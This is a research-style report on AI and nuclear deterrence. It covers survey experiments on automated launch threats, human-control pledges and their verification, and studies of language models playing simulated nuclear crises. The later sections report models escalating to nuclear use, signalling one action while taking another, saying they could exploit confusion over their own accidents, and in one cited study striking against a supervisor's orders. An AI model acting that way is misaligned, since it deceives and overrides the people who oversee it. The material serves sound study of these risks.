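In the first study, in September 2023, 800 British citizens read one of two versions of this threat. In one, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, he had announced that a computer would make the final decision and that Russia's AI would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and in the automated version they had also confirmed that the system was switched on.

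Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. The average estimate was 12.3 percentage points higher for the automated threat. Strong opposition to crossing the line was also more common, at 20 per cent against 10.9 per cent. Between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing it, perhaps because Britain has promised to defend Estonia or because many thought Russia was bluffing.

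Schwartz and Horowitz worried that the sentence about a computer having the final say might have exaggerated the effect, since a real system might allow people to override it. For the second study, in February 2024, they removed that sentence and the matching one about Putin, and surveyed about 1,060 other members of the public. In October 2024 they tested the new wording on 117 members of parliament (MPs). Because so few MPs were available, each read both versions, in random order.

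| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Says who has the final say | Yes | No | No |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both |
| Automation made nuclear use seem likelier | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No clear difference (0.6 points) |
| Automation reduced support for crossing the line | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |
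| Automation made an accident seem likelier | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No clear difference (1.6 points) |

The results are inconsistent. In the second study, people found the automated threat more believable, but the drop in their willingness to defy it was too small to distinguish from chance. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether or not the threat was automated, yet they were less willing to defy the automated one.

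Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two reasons for the MPs' answers. The MPs may have been more cautious about the automated threat because they were less sure of their estimate, since the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. They may also have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters. Either could be true, but the effect is fragile. Nine percentage points of 117 MPs is about ten or eleven people, and on the seven-point scale the MPs used, the average answer moved by only 0.18.

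*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the study, can be used to compare the effect of automating a nuclear threat with the effect of making the threat explicit. Participants first read a vaguer warning from Putin, which said only that Russia could detect NATO missiles and aircraft, and then read one of the two nuclear threats. Among the public in the first study, the share who thought nuclear use likely rose from 35 per cent after the vague warning to 56 per cent after an explicit threat of either kind. On the MPs' seven-point scale, an explicit threat with Putin in charge moved the average answer by 0.39, about twice as much as automation then added. A leader who wants to frighten a rival can therefore get most of the effect by making an explicit nuclear threat, and can still change his mind afterwards.

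Real leaders have also made people believe nuclear threats without automation. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a report that American intelligence at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 per cent if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed.

The experiments also tested whether an automated threat might backfire. In the first study, the automated threat did not make people significantly more afraid of Russia in general, more willing to spend money on defence or more opposed to nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz think this may be because any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed those answers close to their limits. They did not ask the MPs these questions.

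Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the fear of accidents could help a state that is making a threat, because a frightened rival may back down. But in the first study, automation raised the estimated risk of accidental nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line and by about 13 if it did not, so obeying Putin reduced the danger no more than it would have with a person in charge. A threat works best when complying with it brings safety, and complying is less safe when a machine may launch anyway. A government could reasonably conclude that the machine was the problem and try to have it switched off, or attack it.

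### The temptation to bluff

The survey told participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed that the automated system existed. In a real crisis, the main question would be whether it did. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that doubt could weaken the threat, and they leave the effect of that doubt to future research. They suggest that a state could make its claim more convincing by demonstrating the system, announcing it publicly, or telling its rival in private.

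A state would struggle to prove that it had given a computer control over a nuclear launch. A demonstration can show that the computer is able to launch a missile, but not that it is currently connected to the arsenal. A leader could also keep a hidden way to cancel the launch. Foreign intelligence agencies might intercept an order to turn the system on, but the state could have sent a false order over a channel it knew they were monitoring.

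A rival does not need to be sure, however. Suppose it wants something worth 10, and a nuclear war would cost it 100, so it should back down if it thinks the chance of war is above 10 per cent. It puts that chance at 5 per cent if a person is in charge and 90 per cent if the machine is really on. With probability b that the claim is true, the chance of war if it crosses the line is

0.90b + 0.05(1 − b),

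which exceeds 0.10 once b is above about 6 per cent. A claim that is probably false could therefore still work.

A state risks much less by bluffing than by actually turning on the machine. If it turns the machine on, it gains 10 when the rival gives in and expects to lose 90 when the rival does not. For the threat to be worthwhile, the state would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that the rival would give in, or 92 per cent if the system also had a 2 per cent chance of launching by accident during the crisis. If it bluffs, it gains the same 10 when the rival gives in, but when the rival does not, it loses the disputed prize and suffers some embarrassment.

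Rivals can work this out too. If fewer than about one in seventeen claims to have given up control were genuine, rivals would do better to ignore them all. They would then not believe a state that had actually given up control, and its machine would launch.

Leaders also have personal reasons to avoid an automatic launch system. It would take away the most important decision they could make, and they would have to trust its sensors not to mistake an exercise for an attack, with nobody in Petrov's position to doubt the warning. Even an autocrat who distrusts his officers wants to be able to retreat if his survival depends on it, which an automatic system would not let him do.

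An enemy could also try to break into the system. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a series of war games by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which some groups had a cyber weapon to use against a rival's nuclear command network. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of these groups chose to launch a nuclear attack. If real governments acted the same way, an automated threat meant to deter an attack could give a reason to strike to an enemy that thought it had found a flaw in the system.

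Fully automated nuclear threats therefore seem unlikely. A leader who does make one may be desperate, and so more likely than most leaders to mean the threat.

### Sending machines instead of people

Most signals in a crisis are far smaller than a nuclear threat. A government sends a destroyer through a disputed strait, flies bombers near a border or stations troops on an ally's territory. Schelling argued that the small American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army. Its purpose was to ensure that Americans would die in any attack, which would make it very hard for Washington to stay out of the war.

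A drone cannot serve this purpose, because its loss leaves no deaths to avenge. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment. He said the estimated 150 deaths from the strike would have been out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. If the aircraft had carried a crew, he would have been under much more pressure to go ahead. The lack of a crew helped to limit that crisis, but it would also make a line of drones a weak signal of commitment to defend an ally.

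Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *Cheap Fights, Credible Threats* that drones can also show resolve because a state can keep up a drone campaign for years while losing few lives and spending little money. A rival may doubt that an American president would sacrifice hundreds of pilots for a distant island, but could easily believe that the president would keep sending drones. This argument makes sense for threats that a state can carry out with little loss of life or money, but it does not help show whether a state would risk nuclear war.

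*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a Rand Corporation report by Yuna Wong and colleagues, describes a war game about a future crisis in East Asia in which China, the United States and its allies all had autonomous weapons. Crewed systems seemed better for deterrence than uncrewed ones, although replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment to an ally. Players also signalled resolve by giving their machines more or less freedom to act. The speed of the machines led to unintended escalation.

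The players' use of autonomy settings was a small-scale version of throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken. Both tactics fail if the opponent doesn't notice, and an opponent cannot see a setting inside a computer. It might learn of the setting only when a machine opened fire. A single exploratory game is not enough to establish how often this would happen, and players with no real sailors or cities to lose may take more risks than governments would. But it is striking that the players thought so readily of using autonomy to signal resolve, without being told to.

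Escalation depends on who makes the decisions and whose lives are at risk. People controlling drones from a distance can lose several without feeling that they must retaliate, and can pause to ask what happened. But when software controls the weapons and the targets have crews, the software can kill people before a human has decided to start a fight.

In *Deterrence in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2020), James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argues that existing theories of deterrence no longer apply once machines take part, because those theories are about people trying to influence other people. Threats work through fear, pride and concern for reputation, which software lacks. He expects the involvement of machines to be destabilising.

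This is convincing only where software chooses the response, as language models do in some simulated crises. If a president decides how to respond to a drone, the drone's owner is trying to influence a person, so Schelling's theory still applies, although the signal is harder to read.

### An order or a malfunction

When an uncrewed boat crosses into waters that a rival has declared closed, its owner may have sent it as a warning, or its navigation may have failed. The rival may retaliate for something nobody intended if it mistakes a navigation failure for a deliberate act. If it dismisses a real warning as a malfunction, the owner may send a stronger one.

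People make navigational errors too, but a captain can answer the radio, apologise and turn round. An uncrewed boat may have lost contact with its owner, particularly if someone is jamming communications. The chance of a stray boat also rises with the size of the fleet. If a navy operates 200 uncrewed boats and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of straying each day, the chance that at least one will stray is about 18 per cent a day and 86 per cent over a ten-day crisis. A rival should then expect a stray boat even if the other side wants peace.

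The owner can also exploit the confusion by sending a boat across the line on purpose, watching the response and blaming the software. The rival can pretend to believe the excuse, which gives both sides a way to avoid a fight. But if the excuse works once, the owner will probably use it again, and the rival will become less willing to accept it when a boat really does malfunction.

In a crisis between nuclear-armed states, a leader might read a stray uncrewed boat as one more sign of an approaching attack. One boat should not much raise the leader's estimate of the probability of an attack. Several machines failing together would be more alarming, although a shared software fault could easily cause that.

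### Promises to keep people in charge

Several governments have tried to show restraint by promising that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made this promise in a joint statement to a 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, section 1638 of the American defence act for 2025 made it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards.

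The UN General Assembly then adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which these systems will not start a nuclear launch by themselves. According to the United Nations, 118 states voted for it on 1 December 2025, nine voted against and 44 abstained.

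These promises cover different things:

| Statement | What people must control |
|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Section 1638, 2024 | The human actions needed to carry out a president's decision; AI must also not compromise the checks on orders or the workings of the weapons |
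| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | The command, control and communications systems as a whole |

All four would rule out the machine in the Estonia experiments, but they differ on software that advises people. An AI program that summarises intelligence for a president after a missile alarm helps inform the decision, so the 2022 statement should apply to it. The Biden–Xi statement doesn't cover such a program as long as the president gives the order. Neither statement clearly covers software that tracks a rival's submarines or runs a conventional war at high speed.

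Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, might even comply with the Biden–Xi statement, since an officer in a bunker would decide whether to launch. Launch on warning and pre-delegation would also comply. A promise of human control leaves unspecified which human will decide, how much time that person will have, and where the information will come from.

The American military sees no conflict between human control and wide use of AI. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Daryl Kimball quotes the commander of American nuclear forces, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were now "integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret large streams of data. This use is compatible with a person making the final decision. It is unclear whether it fits the 2022 promise, because the three governments have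 not defined what counts as "critical to informing" that decision.

### Who has refused, and why

Schwartz and Horowitz note that Russia has not made a public commitment of this kind. It voted against resolution 80/23, and its UN envoy thinks military AI needs no further restrictions, according to the Russian news site 72news.ru in *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Russia does take part in other UN work on AI, and in November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian resolution supporting the UN's scientific panel on AI and its international dialogue on AI governance.

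Russia's refusal could mean that it wants to keep Perimeter, that it likes its rivals to worry, or that it objects to almost any limit on its weapons. The vote doesn't show which of these is true, because the United States, Britain and France also voted against the resolution, despite having already promised human control. RSIS, a research school in Singapore, notes in *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

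The United States opposed a broader UN resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, from the Arms Control Association, quotes the US delegation as warning against a "global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under central control. On this view, a government can keep people in charge of its own weapons and still object to the UN telling it to.

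In 2026, NPT members came close to agreeing on human control of nuclear weapons. An early draft of their conference's final document called for people to keep control of them at all times. *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*, also from the Arms Control Association, reports that many states supported this and several wanted a clearer rule about decisions to use the weapons. The second revision kept a similar phrase. Hassan Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* describes how the third replaced it with a general reference to discussing the risks and benefits of new technologies. The conference ended without agreeing on any document, as the United Nations reported in *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. It was the third review conference in a row to fail, so AI was not the main obstacle.

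Other states have continued to press for human control of nuclear weapons. In October 2026 an Indian representative told the UN that people should make any decision to use them, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). At a meeting on 4 December, the 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine of those states boycotted the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026). The call makes automating a launch more diplomatically damaging, but it does not bind the nuclear-armed states.

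### Checking a promise about software

None of these statements provides for inspections. Resolution 80/23 asks nuclear-armed states only to tell other countries voluntarily about their policies, and only where this would not harm national security.

Checking whether software complies with agreed limits would be very difficult. An inspector can count missiles in a silo field and recount them a year later, but software has no fixed location, and its owner can replace it minutes after the inspector leaves. Reading the code might reveal a forbidden instruction, but it would also show a rival how to attack the system, so no government is likely to allow it. Even someone with the complete program for a machine-learning system may be unable to predict what it will do in an unfamiliar situation.

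A state that promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions therefore has much the same problem as one that threatens to automate them, because neither can prove that it has done what it says.

Hardware might be easier to check than code. Suppose a missile could be launched only if two people in separate rooms each turned a key that physically closed a circuit. Visitors could inspect the keys and wiring, and watch crews use them in an exercise. They could not rule out a second, hidden circuit, but building one would take more people and leave more evidence than changing a program. States would first have to agree to such visits, and cooperation on arms control is declining. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired in 2026.

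An unverified promise can still be some evidence of a state's intentions. Suppose other governments think there is an 80 per cent chance that a state means to keep people in charge. If 95 per cent of states with that intention would make the promise, and 70 per cent of those secretly planning to automate would make it too, the promise raises the estimate only to about 84 per cent. A refusal would lower it to 40 per cent, though in practice the drop should be smaller, since the votes at the UN show that states also refuse for other reasons.

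A promise can also change what happens inside a government. An officer who objects to an automated system can point to section 1638, and a contractor proposing one has to explain why it is legal. These effects are stronger in countries where legislatures, courts and newspapers can expose a violation than in Russia or China. But section 1638 is a statement of policy that a later Congress could repeal.

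Public promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons are most useful for ruling out computers with the power to launch. Few leaders want such a system, so they lose little by promising not to build one. Without these promises, though, rivals might fear that the other side was building one and feel that they should too. Governments do want AI in other parts of nuclear command, such as combining intelligence and assessing alarms. The promises about these uses are vague, and governments are more tempted to interpret them loosely.

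### An agreement about incidents

Rules about how machines behave would be easier to check than rules about how they work. Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on behaviour in 2021, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. The 1972 agreement required ships to keep clear of each other, banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships and set up regular meetings to discuss what had gone wrong, but it did not limit how many ships either navy had.

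An agreement for autonomous systems could apply similar rules to uncrewed ships and aircraft. Horowitz and Scharre also suggested keeping autonomous weapons out of certain areas and marking machines to show how autonomous they were. Markings would be easy to fake, but both sides could use radar to check whether machines kept a minimum distance, however they were programmed. The owner would be responsible for a breach whether an order or a malfunction caused it, so it would have a reason to fix unreliable machines and would find it harder to excuse a breach by blaming the computer.

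Progress on a global agreement is slow. In November 2026 a UN conference on autonomous weapons ended with a promise of further talks within two years. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted rules for weapons with little or no human oversight, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. An agreement between two navies on safe distances would require much less of them. The 1972 agreement was possible during the Cold War because each side was tired of having its own ships hit.

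Machines would have one advantage under such an agreement. If an uncrewed boat strays, its owner can quickly report the fault and invite the other side to disable it. A navy could never make that offer for a ship with 300 sailors on board. Giving up an expensive boat is more convincing than an apology, because a government that had sent it on purpose would be reluctant to lose it and whatever its computers had recorded.

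## What language models do in simulated nuclear crises

Promises to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons mostly leave officials free to ask a language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to write text of its own, what a rival is likely to do and how to respond. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having said in some form that humans will control any decision to use the weapons. (They include Russia, which Schwartz and Horowitz do not.)

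In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) imagine a staff officer at the American military headquarters in Europe who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official, suggests in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that a model could also combine intelligence faster than people can and identify targets that no longer need attacking.

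A president who makes the final decision still chooses among the options that staff present, using the estimates that come with them. A model's account of a rival's moves, like any AI-written intelligence summary, may raise the president's estimate of p, the probability of an attack. If the model's list of options leaves out a pause in the fighting, waiting may look worse than it is. Researchers cannot observe these effects in a real nuclear crisis, so they have tested models in simulated ones.

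### Twenty-one games

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play rival leaders in a nuclear crisis: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One of the two invented countries had 1,944 nuclear warheads and better technology, while the other had 347 warheads and a much larger army.

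On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its rival's credibility, then forecast the rival's next action. It then announced an intended action (its signal) and chose its actual action, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a score, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions of the options.

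The game also included accidents. Whenever a side took a nuclear-level action, which could be as mild as announcing that it was considering using nuclear weapons, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with an action one to three steps higher. Only that side knew the escalation was accidental.

Each model played 14 sides, counting both copies in its game against itself. The table shows the share of those sides that reached each level:

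| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The last row covers three cases of all-out war. Two were GPT-5.2's, but it had chosen a lower step each time: a final warning, one step below all-out war, in one case, and several tactical strikes, three steps below, in the other. The accident rule raised both to all-out war. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately in the third case, on the fourth turn of a game in which it had been briefed that the rival was about to attack.

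In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest option they chose, 45 times, was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. The rate was lower after tactical nuclear use or anything higher, though Payne gives it as 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent (4 of 28 cases) in another. He concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred the models and that the taboo against using nuclear weapons hardly restrained them.

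### What the totals count

At least one side passed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes this as models reaching for the nuclear trigger 95 per cent of the time, but the rate per choice was far lower. The models made 28 choices at that level before the last turn of a game. Even if both sides had also made one on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of 658 choices, or 11 per cent.

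Some of those actions were threats. The scale places a threat to destroy cities (850) above a tactical strike (450), so a side that only made the threat also counts as passing the tactical threshold. According to Payne, three such threats came before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. An accident could also turn a lesser threat into a strike.

The 25 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated after conventional actions. If that rate was 10 per cent rather than, say, 40 per cent, nuclear actions made opponents more likely to back down rather than less. The figure also measures only whether opponents backed down during a confrontation, whereas much of deterrence consists of preventing attacks from starting.

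Signals had little chance to deter a rival immediately because, under the detailed rules, each side saw the other's signal only after the turn was over, together with the action. A signal could still build a reputation, and conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that") could influence later turns. Of 285 such threats, 27 per cent preceded a de-escalation.

### What the rules rewarded

The side that took the more escalatory action on a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of five points won the game outright. Territory stood for any kind of advantage, and the scoring did not reward a state for avoiding damage to its own cities. A concession could therefore only help the other side, which makes it less surprising that no model offered one.

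The rules also weakened retaliation, which this report assumes is secure. Mutual destruction ended a game only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. Under Payne's scoring, a side that launched alone could win before its rival could respond, whereas in the earlier calculation a leader who struck first against secure forces lost 95 out of 100.

Threats to destroy cities gained little territory until a player had used a tactical nuclear weapon, so players had a reason to use one. The models did not receive the scores, but they received the changes in territory after each turn.

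Some of the briefings also encouraged escalation. The one for the first-strike scenario said that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, while whoever hesitated faced annihilation. A leader who believed this would estimate p as high and the loss from striking as low. Gemini's attack on the fourth turn was a reasonable response to those beliefs, so it is weak evidence of what Gemini would advise a country whose rival could certainly retaliate.

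The rules do not fully explain the models' behaviour, because different models behaved differently under the same rules. In a game against Gemini, Claude received the first-strike briefing and noted that its intelligence had significant gaps. It warned that acting on poor intelligence could start the war it was trying to prevent. Its first move was to return its forces to their starting positions, and it later won the game. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. A government's choice of model could therefore affect the advice it gets, though these games do not show how large the effect would be.

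### GPT-5.2 and the deadline

Nine games were open-ended, with only a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. It passed the threshold for tactical nuclear use on one of the six sides it played in open-ended games and on all eight sides it played in games with a deadline.

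In one game over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

This change is unlikely to be luck. If the nine cases of passing the threshold had fallen at random among GPT-5.2's 14 sides, the chance of only one falling among the six open-ended sides would be about 3 in 1,000. (Two of those six were in the same game, which weakens the calculation a little.)

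The deadline is less clearly the cause, because the two groups of games also used different scenarios. The open-ended games were about keeping allies and about rising and declining powers. The games with deadlines were about scarce minerals, a feared first strike, the survival of a government and a military standoff. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects. He mentions that GPT-5.2 de-escalated in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, which supports his explanation, but he gives no figures for those rounds. Playing every scenario both with and without a deadline would be a better test.

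A deadline in a game also differs from one in a war, because players face no consequences after the last turn. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, suggested that human players also tend to use nuclear weapons on the last day of a war game. A real government whose army is about to collapse faces something like a deadline, but the enemy can still strike its cities the next day.

Even so, the earlier calculation predicts that a human leader's threshold for striking falls sharply when waiting means losing nearly everything, and GPT-5.2 behaved similarly. A model that shows restraint in a calm test may therefore not show it when a briefing describes defeat as certain.

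### Credibility, forecasts and accidents

Payne also argues that a crisis can escalate faster when both sides find each other credible. His evidence is the three games that models played against themselves. Two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible and finished in 7 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other just as credible, but their game lasted 40 turns. Two copies of Gemini had little credibility and finished in 9 turns. One game fits the argument, another contradicts it, and each pair played a different scenario, so the games don't settle whether mutual credibility speeds up escalation.

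The models' forecasts are more relevant to an adviser's work. Claude's were wrong by an average of 85 points on the scale, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. The worst errors came when a rival changed its behaviour. Gemini twice predicted that GPT-5.2 would stop short of a nuclear strike, on the grounds that its past actions had fallen short of its threats. Each time, GPT-5.2 then launched one of its two most destructive attacks. Human analysts make this mistake too, so a model's forecasts may fail in the same crises as theirs.

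Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions raised the option of telling the rival that an escalation had been unintended, but no model did so. When a rival had an accident, the models treated it as evidence of the rival's aggression or unreliability. Some wrote that they could exploit the confusion about their own accidents, which made sense in a game that rewarded intimidation. In a real crisis, quickly admitting an accident would do little harm and might prevent a war, so never suggesting it is a serious fault in an adviser.

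Payne describes some gaps between signals and actions as deception. But in his turn-by-turn account of one game, he lists the result of an accident as GPT-5.2's action. If he did the same in his totals, he counted some accidents as deception.

### Single questions instead of games

In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the data company Scale AI, asked eight models to recommend an action in 151 short scenarios written by specialists in international relations. Half the scenarios were about escalation, and the rest were about arms control, building nuclear weapons, or stopping another state from building them. The researchers turned these into 9,514 questions by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences to some versions. They asked each model every question five times, with the answer choices in a random order, and collected about 380,000 responses.

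In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Some versions included extra sentences describing the situation as a threat to the country's survival and raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike.

| Model | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Same answer all five times | Change in nuclear answers with the extra sentences |
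|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 47% | +1.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20% | 0.8% | 25% | +8.3 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 8% | 0.7% | 49% | +1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 1.9% | 72% | 0.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 22% | 1.0% | 31% | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% | Under 0.01% | 47% | +4.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9% | 0.7% | 36% | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | 15% | 0.9% | 37% | +2.2 |

The changes were statistically significant only for DeepSeek, GLM and GPT-5.2. The country being advised affected the answers more than the extra sentences did. Averaged over all the models, the share of nuclear answers was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. This gap may reflect differences in countries' nuclear policies rather than bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

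The models nearly always avoided recommending nuclear use, which fits the nuclear taboo much better than Payne's results do. They recommended nuclear threats far more often. In one scenario, after Chinese conventional strikes had destroyed half of America's nuclear arsenal, Gemini rejected a nuclear first strike as disproportionate and advised the United States to threaten nuclear use if the attacks continued. Many strategists might give the same advice, but Jensen and colleagues did not collect answers from experts, so the test can't show whether the models are more or less aggressive than people.

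In 24 per cent of the escalation questions, the same model gave a nuclear answer on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others, which is a problem for anyone who wants its advice. If a model recommends a nuclear threat on one attempt in five, an official who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once, and could show the president only that answer. Recording every attempt would make this harder. But a consistent model is not necessarily a restrained one, since Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

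A model's answers about escalation also poorly predicted its answers on other subjects. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, yet it rejected arms-control agreements 69 per cent of the time. All eight models advised against building nuclear weapons in at least 99 per cent of their answers.

The fixed list of answers probably influenced the results. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of questions with "none of the above" as an extra choice, the models picked it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control. In all 14 arms-control cases, they proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met. A human adviser would want to consult allies, send a private message or ask for more information, and the original list allowed none of these.

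### The effect of the set-up

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments, with very different results. The third, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), tested nine models in a game where only one side had nuclear weapons. The rival could not retaliate, launching won the game immediately, and the models were told that the leadership expected to win.

| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 faced | How often it chose nuclear use |
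|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | A single question with no score | Under 0.01% of escalation answers |
| Payne, open-ended games | A contest for territory | 1 of 6 sides passed the threshold |
| Payne, games with a deadline | The same contest with a final turn | 8 of 8 sides passed the threshold |
| Touchent, in English | A launch that wins without retaliation | All 90 runs |

These rates are not directly comparable, because a model has many chances to use a nuclear weapon during a game but only one when it answers a question. Payne's games with a deadline averaged 11 turns. Over that many turns, a model that recommended nuclear use in 2 per cent of its answers would do so at least once in about 20 per cent of games. That is still far below eight out of eight, so most of the difference must come from the scoring, the briefings and the pressure of the game, and none of these figures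 describes a fixed tendency of GPT-5.2.

Small changes to the instructions can also have large effects. In a version of Touchent's game where the nuclear power was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs when prompted in English and in none when prompted in Japanese. When the English prompt also told it to write its analysis in English, the rate rose to 93 per cent, compared with 37 per cent when it was told to write the analysis in Japanese. Four of the nine models showed a clear language effect, while the other five launched in most runs in either language.

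Elbaum and Panter used this sensitivity to make a model more cautious. They adapted a war game that Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published in 2024, in which five earlier models each ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly and, rarely, to nuclear use. The worst was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training with human feedback. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar results from 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders.

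In the adapted game, asking a small model, Mistral-7B, to think privately about ways to de-escalate cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent. Nuclear actions fell from about six in ten runs to none. Making the model's choice of words less random cut the score by 48 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

Their result shows that a model's tendency to escalate can be easy to correct. But they tested one small model, and their score measured only how much the countries escalated, not whether they achieved their aims, so a model that always advised surrender would score very well. If fewer than 50 words can make a model much more cautious, a few words added carelessly or with hostile intent might also make it more aggressive.

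### Whether any government would listen

The commentary in AI Frontiers argues that research like this tests a situation that will not arise, because political leaders would not give up nuclear decisions and trust their own judgement too much to follow a machine's advice blindly. It also argues that armed forces have less use for AI in nuclear targeting than in conventional fighting, because most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance. It cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI products, none of which was for nuclear decisions. It suggests that researchers work instead on arms races, misperception and weapons that shorten warning times.

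The commentary's argument is convincing about machines that make decisions and leaders who obey them. It is weaker on AI that influences leaders indirectly, by shaping the intelligence they receive without their knowledge. The commentary itself warns that models trained on the open internet make errors when armed forces use them, and that such errors could add to miscalculation. Its argument therefore challenges the idea of a model as commander more than the need to test models as advisers.

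Others think the simulations could be useful if people stopped treating them as predictions. Leo Keay's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay for the London defence institute RUSI, finds that the King's College games offer limited insight into real escalation. In his own simulations, Keay gives models military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human war games, then runs a crisis hundreds of times. One scenario is a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use usually occurs when a country is about to lose the regional war, not when its own survival is at stake. It tends to stay limited and seldom brings a clear victory.

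Keay wants human staff to use such runs to map the ways a crisis could escalate or end. Repeating the simulation makes rare sequences of events easier to find. If a dangerous sequence occurs in 1 per cent of runs, 300 runs have a 95 per cent chance of showing it at least once, while five human war games with the same odds would have about a 5 per cent chance. Staff could then ask whether the sequence is plausible and how to prevent it. But they should not treat the 1 per cent as a real-world probability, and the model may never produce some sequences that could happen, however many times it is run.

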